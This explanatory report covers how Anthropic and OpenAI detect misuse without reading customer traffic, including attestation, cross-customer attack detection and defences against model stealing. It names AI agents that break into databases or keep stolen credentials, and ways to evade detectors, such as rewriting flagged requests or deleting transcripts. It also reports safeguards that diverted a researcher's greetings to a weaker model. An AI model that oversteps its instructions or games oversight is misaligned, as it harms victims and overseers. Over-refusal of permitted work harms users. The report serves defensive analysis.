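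The software looks for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's examples include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs that somebody has stolen a customer's credentials. The software can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. Anthropic has described one operation against about 50 organisations in which an agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic's examples do not include model extraction.

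When the software flags transcripts, it creates a *Safety Case*. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the transcripts' identification numbers. The customer's security team looks up the transcripts in its own storage, decides what happened and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert and some monitoring metadata, but no prompts or answers. For example, if a thief uses a bank's stolen key, Anthropic might learn that the bank has an open case about stolen credentials, but only the bank can read what the thief asked.

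Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and Turow expects the storage fees to be "immaterial". Staffing the alert queue, which Help Net Security points out is now the customer's job, may cost more. If the software wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20,000 daily sessions, the security team would have 20 false alarms to clear each day. Anthropic's September announcement gives no false positive rate, so a customer can't estimate this work in advance.

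### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, explains the need for it with an example. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may suggest preparation for an attack.

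OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two places to store the queries. Customers with zero data retention keep them on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they raise an alert, the customer receives all of it, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

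OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account, even though its staff can't read the queries behind it. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can check its own records and choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. The one exception to this privacy is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material, and its staff review them, because US law requires the company to report such material.

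OpenAI's documentation of 23 November describes PSP in more detail, together with a stricter arrangement for severe risks.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Where the text is | Human review by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention with PSP | The customer has OpenAI's approval and sets up its own storage | Customer's storage | No |
| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI withdraws zero data retention for a model from a particular customer | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
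| Safety Retention | OpenAI considers it necessary to investigate or prevent severe-risk activity | OpenAI keeps content that its classifiers flag | Yes, for flagged content |

(The exception for images applies to zero data retention and Private Retention as well.)

The second row differs from the August preview in two ways. OpenAI had said that customers would control the keys to any text on its servers, but the documentation says only that the logs are encrypted, not who holds the keys. The documentation also says that OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests, but comparing conversations could fail if only a sample is kept. If OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged conversations, it would have both halves of Houze's example only 1% of the time.

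### What was available in December 2026

Both systems were in use by then, but only for some business customers. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, after private tests with Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe. It works on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic has promised support for Microsoft Foundry, which was not available when the beta opened. According to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September. The rollout excludes consumer ChatGPT plans.

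Customers know more about who receives an alert than about how well the software works. Neither company's first announcement reports how many attacks its software caught or missed in tests. In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how far back each scan looks. A scan can cover at most the 30 days on record, but it might cover only the last few. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* similarly criticized the lack of technical detail about PSP. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

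EFS is also meant to replace the temporary zero data retention waiver for Fable. On Bedrock, the waiver ends by 31 December 2026. The 24 November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which applies to every platform, gives no end date and lets Anthropic withdraw the waiver, for instance after misuse.

A Bedrock customer that loses the waiver can move to EFS, let AWS keep the standard 30-day record, or go back to an older model. Foundry customers can't move to EFS until Anthropic supports it there, so the lack of an end date matters more to them. Until customers with the waiver switch, Anthropic's classifiers still check their requests as they arrive.

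### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects the stored record, but the detector has to decrypt the record to read it. A customer who holds the keys can refuse access or withdraw it later, but the keys don't stop a program with access from copying the text elsewhere. The customer therefore needs separate assurance that the program only produces alerts.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the company that runs the machine. The processor encrypts the memory of a program running in the TEE and decrypts it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. People in the industry call this approach *confidential computing*.

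The customer also needs to know which program is inside, and learns this through *remote attestation*. The owner first gives the program to the customer or an auditor, who computes its *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone changes a single character of the program. Below, m is the hash of the approved program. The check then has four steps.

1. The customer sends the machine a random number r.
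2. The program creates a pair of keys. Anybody can use the public key pk to encrypt a message, but only the program can decrypt it.
3. The processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded and signs the three values together, using a secret key that comes with the chip:

   report = Sign(m, r, pk).

4. The customer checks the signature with the chip manufacturer's certificate, confirms that r is the number it sent, and compares m with the hash of the approved program.

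If everything matches, the customer encrypts its storage key with pk and sends it. The random number prevents the machine from replaying an old report. Including pk in the report ensures that only the approved program can decrypt the storage key. If the owner had added a line that uploads the text, the processor would report a different hash and the customer would not send its key.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is harmless, so somebody has to read the code. Even alerts with no text could leak information. If each alert has one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each can carry 6 bits. A malicious detector could then reveal a 256-bit password in 43 false alerts. Restricting the detector to such alerts makes a leak much slower than if it could send transcripts, and an auditor who examines the code could prevent the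 leak.

Encrypting data in memory and on its way to a graphics processor takes time, which matters more for short calculations that move a lot of data than for long ones. The owner also needs suitable chips. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* quotes Shekar, who leads OpenAI's work on private processing, as saying that the company is acquiring confidential computing capacity so that it can expand. Maintenance is also harder, because engineers can't look inside a running program to find a fault, and each update has a new hash that customers or their auditors must approve.

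TEEs also have known weaknesses. The isolation doesn't hide everything a program does, and researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets by observing its timing, memory access or power use. Physical access to the machine makes more attacks possible, and the cloud company always has that access. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge attestation reports for an unprotected program. A bug in the approved program can also leak data, and the customer has to trust the chip manufacturer.

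OpenAI uses this technology in Private Inference, a separate product that hides prompts and answers from OpenAI while the model processes them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers was testing it, and OpenAI has not given a date for wider release. Neither the PSP announcement nor the EFS announcement says that the detector runs in a TEE. OpenAI is at least considering hardware protection for safety checks. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes supporting these checks with encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

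Without attestation, an EFS customer relies on access controls and contracts. This requires less trust on Bedrock than on the Claude Platform, because AWS already processes the customer's queries and Anthropic doesn't operate the scan. On either service, the company that runs the model has the text in memory while the model answers, so a TEE around the detector alone would still leave the text exposed to that company at that earlier stage.

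The X-ray firm could use a TEE to protect its own private data as well as the hospital's queries, which is more than these companies need. After both check the attestation, the firm could send its encrypted training embeddings to the protected program, and the hospital could send its encrypted queries. The program would return only whether a query is too far from the training data. This would take much less computation than searching encrypted embeddings, but privacy would depend on the chip rather than on mathematics alone. As with encrypted search, the answers could still leak training data.

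### Attacks spread across several customers

A detector with access to only one customer's record can compare requests across that customer's accounts and sessions, but it can't connect them to the small parts of an attack that the same person carries out through other companies. Anthropic argued for retention partly because it needed to compare data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also named coordination across accounts as a risk, but neither company explained in its announcement how its detector would compare text from different customers.

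Suppose a thief has stolen keys from 300 companies and sends ten queries with each. If each company also sends 1,500 ordinary queries, the thief's ten are about 0.7% of its traffic. The MMD detector of Liu and colleagues, which compares a batch of queries with past traffic, caught only 59.0% of batches in which 5% of the queries were attacks, so it would almost certainly miss the thief's queries in every company's record.

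Combining the records would help, because the smallest attack share that the detector can find shrinks with the square root of the number of queries. With 300 times as many queries, it could find a share about 17 times smaller. A 10% share, which it caught 93.7% of the time in batches of 1,500 queries, corresponds to about 0.6% of the combined traffic. The detector would therefore probably find the thief's 0.7% share if the honest traffic of the 300 companies resembled the reference set.

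The metadata that Anthropic receives can help only after a detector raises an alert. If 40 banks had a case about stolen credentials in the same hour, Anthropic could connect the cases. In the example, no company's record triggers an alert, so Anthropic has no cases to connect. The classifiers that check single requests still cover all customers, but this kind of attack is designed to get past them.

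The companies could compare records without pooling the text. The MMD is the distance between two averages, if each query x is first converted into a suitable list of numbers f(x):

MMD² = ‖average of f(x) − average of f(y)‖².

Each customer's detector could send the owner only its average, and the owner could then average the results from all 300 customers. If every customer has the same number of queries, this equals the average over all 450,000 queries. An average over 1,500 queries reveals much less than their text, but an average over a handful can expose a single query, as with the class means of rare diseases. Neither company has announced such a feature.

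### Improving the detector

A company that can read its detector's alerts can see why an innocent query looked suspicious and correct the detector. It can also search old traffic for attacks the detector missed. With EFS, Anthropic can't do either with a customer's data, and it doesn't train its classifiers on that data.

Anthropic does get some information from customers' reports. If security teams close 150 of 200 cases as false alarms, it knows that a quarter of the alerts were correct. It doesn't know what the 150 had in common unless the customers explain, and it learns nothing about attacks that produced no alert. The reports may also be unreliable. A busy team might close cases without reading the transcripts, and a company that has broken Anthropic's rules has a reason to call every alert false.

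Both owners can still learn from other data, such as traffic from customers who accept the standard 30-day record. A detector that works well on that data may do worse on a bank's traffic, because a bank's security staff ask about stolen passwords for legitimate reasons. OpenAI's appeals process should supply some of these difficult examples, but only from customers who choose to share them.

Unlike zero data retention, storing records lets the owner search the last 30 days again with an improved detector. The owner sees only the change in the number of alerts, so it would still need the customers to check whether the extra ones are real.

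### When the customer is the attacker

EFS and PSP suit cases in which the customer is a victim. If somebody steals a bank's key, or the bank's agent breaks into a database, the bank wants to find out and has the staff to investigate. A customer that is attacking somebody or copying the model wants to avoid detection, and with EFS it controls the storage, the keys and the human review.

Such a customer could ignore its Safety Cases or use them to improve its attack. Each alert lists the transcripts that caused it, so the customer could rewrite those requests and try again until no new case appeared. Companies that return an abnormality score with every answer create a similar problem.

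The companies address this mainly by receiving a signal too. Anthropic gets an alert even if the customer does nothing, and OpenAI can act on the category and severity alone. If the risk is severe, OpenAI can also place the customer under Safety Retention and have its staff read flagged content. But it promises the customer written notice first, so a guilty customer can stop or switch services before anyone reads anything. The notice protects honest customers from secret surveillance, and OpenAI can't easily withhold it from only the guilty ones.

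These answers depend on the detector scanning the whole record. A customer with full control of its storage could delete the incriminating transcripts before the next scan. A TEE wouldn't prevent this, because the approved program would report correctly on an incomplete record.

The host could make such deletions visible without keeping the text. As it sends each transcript t_i to the customer's storage, it would compute

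h_i = H(h_{i−1}, t_i),

where H is a hash function and h_{i−1} is the result for the previous transcript. It would keep only the latest value, which takes 32 bytes with a common hash function. At the next scan, the detector would repeat the calculation on the stored transcripts. If the customer had removed or changed one, the final value would not match. The host couldn't recover the missing text, but it would know that the record was incomplete and could suspend the account until the customer explained why. Neither Anthropic's announcement of EFS nor OpenAI's preview of PSP mentions a check of this kind.

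## Acting on a flagged query

When a check flags a query, the host can refuse it, delay the answer, ask the customer for proof of identity, suspend the account or return a less useful answer. These options require control over different parts of the service and do different amounts of harm if the flag is wrong.

### Refusal, delay, identity checks and suspension

To refuse a query, the host has to finish the check before the customer gets the whole answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if a request looks suspicious, customers with zero data retention may get an error instead of an answer, or partway through one. OpenAI uses these blocks for them in addition to its usual suspensions, presumably because it can't read their traffic later.

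A refusal also shows an attacker which wording to avoid next time. Anthropic bills for some refused requests so that repeated attempts cost money, including requests that its distillation classifier stops before Claude writes anything. It says the classifiers behind these billed refusals have its lowest false positive rates, but customers who are wrongly refused still pay.

Delaying an answer gives the host time for a slower check. For some requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI tells users that extra safety checks may take time and offers a faster, less capable model instead. A daily query limit slows copying only if the attacker has few accounts. If each account is limited to 100 queries a day, an attacker who needs 50,000 queries would take 500 days with one account, but could finish in a day with 500.

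Asking users to prove their identity requires access to the account records. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it sent suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, and affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Requiring proof of identity makes it harder to open hundreds of accounts under false names, though a verified user can still send a harmful query.

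Suspending an account affects everyone who shares it. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can suspend one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. If a company resold the X-ray model to 200 clinics through one account, one dishonest clinic could cause the other 199 to lose access.

### Adaptive Misinformation

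A host can also answer a suspected copier with false information. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) assumes that copiers lack realistic data and therefore send out-of-distribution queries. Its defence flags a query when the model's highest class probability is too low, and answers it with a second network trained to be wrong.

The highest probability is a poor OOD score on many networks, so Kariyappa and Qureshi improved it with *outlier exposure*, the training method of Hendrycks and colleagues. The owner adds images **x**′ from an unrelated collection and trains the model f to give every class the same probability on them. If U stands for these equal probabilities, the training loss is

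average of L(f(**x**), y) + λ · average of L(f(**x**′), U),

where y is the correct class of a normal image **x**, and λ sets the weight of the outliers. With two diagnoses, U is (0.5, 0.5). Under the usual cross-entropy loss, answering an outlier with (0.97, 0.03) costs 1.77, while answering (0.5, 0.5) costs 0.69. The model therefore learns to be unsure about outliers but stays confident about ordinary X-rays. Only the owner can do this, because it means retraining the model on the private data.

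The second network, f̂, learns to give the correct class a low probability. The customer receives a blend of the two networks' answers:

**y**′ = (1 − α) f(**x**) + α f̂(**x**), with α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ))).

Here y_max is the highest probability in f(**x**), τ is the threshold, and ν determines how abruptly the blend changes. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, which makes the change so abrupt that two nearly identical X-rays can get opposite diagnoses. Suppose τ is 0.9 and the second network gives an enlarged heart a probability of 0.05 for both X-rays. If the main model gives it 0.905, α is 0.007 and the customer receives 0.90. If the main model gives it 0.895, α is 0.993 and the customer receives 0.06.

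In tests on four image classifiers, Adaptive Misinformation lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40%, while legitimate users lost less than 0.5%. Its largest advantage over an earlier defence, which distorts every answer, was on a classifier of flowers, where a copy reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under the earlier defence. That advantage came with a larger loss for legitimate users, whose accuracy fell from 98.2% to about 91% under both defences.

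The legitimate images in these tests came from the same collections as the training data, as they did in the tests of D-ADD, which returns random answers. A customer with unusual images would therefore presumably get more false answers and might not notice. An attacker could try to discard false answers by keeping only the confident ones, so Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest making false answers look as confident as true ones. However, an honest clinic would then no longer have low confidence as a warning sign.

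### MISLEADER

A rival with realistic X-rays would get true answers from Adaptive Misinformation, because his queries aren't OOD. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that such attackers are increasingly likely, since many models learn from broad public data that attackers can also get. The paper's defence replaces the owner's model with a set of models that are harder to imitate. Everyone gets the same answers, so the owner doesn't have to identify attackers.

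The owner trains each replacement *d* against a simulated copier *s*. It crops, flips, distorts and recolours its training images to produce altered images **x̃**, which stand in for the attacker's queries. In each round, *s* first learns to imitate *d* on the altered images. Then *d* changes to reduce

L(t(**x**), d(**x**)) − λ · L(s(**x̃**), d(**x̃**)),

where *t* is the original model. The first term keeps *d* close to the original on ordinary images, and in practice also to the correct labels. The second rewards *d* for answers that *s* fails to imitate. With λ = 0.1, a replacement with losses of 0.20 and 0.50 scores 0.15. One with losses of 0.22 and 1.00 scores 0.12, so training favours it, although it follows the original slightly less closely.

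The owner trains three replacement models with different network designs and averages their probabilities. In tests on single replacements, copies were most accurate when they had the same design as the model they imitated, and mixing designs makes it harder for a copy to match.

The table shows the accuracy of the copies. In the first two attacks, a generator produced the queries. In the third, the attacker used existing images that Cheng and colleagues describe as similar to the training data.

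| Attack | 10 classes, no defence | 10 classes, MISLEADER | 100 classes, no defence | 100 classes, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, using probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| Generated images, using class names only | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Existing images | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

Legitimate users got slightly more accurate results. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 94.91% to 95.46% with 10 classes and from 76.71% to 78.15% with 100 classes. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to combining several models.

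The first row overstates the protection, because an attacker who receives probabilities can ignore all but the most likely class. The copies in the second row used only that class and reached 71.0% and 55.8% with fewer queries (8 and 10 million, against 20 and 200 million). A rival with his own X-rays would also still get accurate diagnoses, as Shafran and colleagues warned. MISLEADER causes no false alarms, but the host must run three networks for each query.

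### The cost of false alarms

The other responses all depend on a detector, so every false alarm does some harm. Suppose a host checks 10,000 traffic windows of 1,500 queries each, and in ten of those windows, 10% of the queries belong to an attack. The table uses the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for the MMD detector and the Mahalanobis score.

| | MMD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
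| False positive rate | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| True positive rate at a 10% attack share | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| False alarms among 9,990 legitimate windows | About 30 | About 1,419 |
| Attacks found among 10 | About 9 | About 8 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | About 1 in 4 | About 1 in 170 |

At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewing the MMD alarms would take about 10 hours and reviewing the Mahalanobis alarms about 357. If each window came from a different account, a host that used the MMD detector to suspend accounts without review would suspend three innocent customers for every attacker. With the Mahalanobis score, it would suspend one in seven innocent customers.

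These rates are uncertain. Across three runs, the false positive rate varied by about 0.3 percentage points for MMD and 9.6 for Mahalanobis. In one run, the MMD detector's rate was 1.1%, which would mean about 110 false alarms instead of 30.

The host could wait for a second flagged window before acting. If errors were independent between windows, this would reduce the MMD detector's false alarms from 30 to about 0.1 and still find about nine attacks. But a law firm whose questions differ from other customers' will differ again in the next window, so waiting removes only the false alarms that occur by chance, not those caused by customers whose questions are always unusual.

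### Who can respond

Whoever detects an attack may not be able to stop it. The table shows who normally controls each response.

| Response | Owner runs the model | Cloud company runs the model | Copy at the customer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or delay a query | Owner | Cloud company | Customer; owner through a detector built into the copy |
| Ask for identity | Owner | Cloud company | Customer, for its own staff |
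| Suspend access | Owner | Cloud company | Customer, for its own staff; owner can end the licence |
| Return a less useful answer | Owner | Cloud company; owner through the software it supplies | Owner through the software it supplies |

An owner that uses a cloud company can build MISLEADER into its software before delivery, but has to ask the cloud company to suspend someone who is copying the model. A dishonest customer with full control of its copy of the software could remove a built-in detector. MISLEADER would be harder to remove because the copy wouldn't include the original model. But a customer who can read the weights already has three working replacements for that model.

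On Amazon Bedrock, AWS can suspend access to one model or to the whole service. An honest company could lose access because nobody reads the inbox where AWS sends its questions. Anthropic doesn't receive the queries, so it can't use them to judge an appeal against such a suspension.

Microsoft describes a longer process for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers score harmful content and repeated patterns of use, and an AI model usually reviews what they flag. If the automated result is too uncertain, Microsoft employees may make the decision. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before a suspension. Microsoft may suspend the customer without that chance if the abuse is severe or repeated. Some customers with confidential data are exempt from human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for them.

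A company that can't see who is using a model may also restrict access in advance. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers who have zero data retention or who use the models through other companies' platforms.

### Legitimate users who look unusual

A detector's false positive rate can be low on average but high for a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 legitimate X-rays show a rare anatomy, and the detector flags 60 of those and 40 of the other 9,900. The false positive rate is 1% overall, but 60% for patients with the rare anatomy and 0.4% for everyone else. If the clinic repeats the X-ray, the detector will probably flag the same patients again.

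Speakers of less common languages may have a similar problem. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues used a sentence encoder built for English, and they acknowledge that their study doesn't cover all languages. Such an encoder may place most Faroese questions close together, whatever their subject. A window of queries from a Faroese school would then look unlike past traffic even if the pupils asked ordinary questions. Liu and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for speakers of these languages.

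Researchers can look suspicious because they work on the subjects that classifiers are meant to detect. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Claude Fable 5 switched to a weaker model on the first message of nearly every session on his account, even when he had only typed a greeting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that reducing both false alarms and missed requests takes repeated tuning.

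The same safeguards affected people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an independent test in which Fable's pass rate was 22.0% overall but fell to 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had diverted answers to Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice the switch would have attributed the older model's failures to Fable.

For the X-ray firm, the safest response to a strange image is to withhold the automatic diagnosis and send the image to a radiologist. A false alarm then takes some of the radiologist's time. Under Adaptive Misinformation, the same false alarm could give a patient with a rare condition a wrong diagnosis.

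### Notice, evidence and appeal

A customer whose query was wrongly flagged first needs to know that a check changed the answer. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible* (2026), Anthropic now tells users when it refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model. Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to evade and may cause more false positives while it adjusts them. To limit how much this helps attackers, the host can tell the customer which request was flagged and what kind of concern it raised, but withhold the score and threshold.

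A blocked customer may learn little about why it was blocked. *Azure AI Foundry HTTP 403 "unusual behavior" block on Elevate-grant resource* (BharatDharmaAcademyLimited, 2026) is an Australian charity's account of a case from May 2026. Microsoft's service had blocked the charity's access to its models for more than 24 hours, with a message about "unusual behavior". A volunteer on a Microsoft forum suggested that the charity had triggered the block by using one key from both Virginia and Sydney and sending bursts of test requests after idle periods. The charity asked Microsoft for the actual reason, but its support plan didn't allow it to open a technical ticket.

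Le (2026), in *Azure AI Foundry*, reported a similar block after running a small batch of requests. Three days later, a Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse detection system's block on the account's resource was intentional and that changing settings would not restore access. Le could only appeal and explain how he used the service. Neither customer received the queries or measurements that led to the block.

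OpenAI's cybersecurity suspensions last seven days, and a customer who needs access sooner can contact support. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* offers a form to users who think the company wrongly banned them. Under zero data retention, the host may have no stored text to check an appeal against, so a customer who wants to prove a query was harmless should keep its own copy.

From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In the previous six months it banned 1.45 million accounts, according to the report's January edition. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* gives 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans for that period, or about one for every 31.

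These figures don't give the false positive rate. They cover bans for many reasons, including opening an account from an unsupported country, and probably include many fake accounts whose operators never appealed. Some honest users will also have given up without appealing. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) gives separate figures, but only for some features of Claude.ai, the company's consumer service. A company that sends queries to Claude from its own software can't use them to find out how often Anthropic blocks customers like it by mistake.
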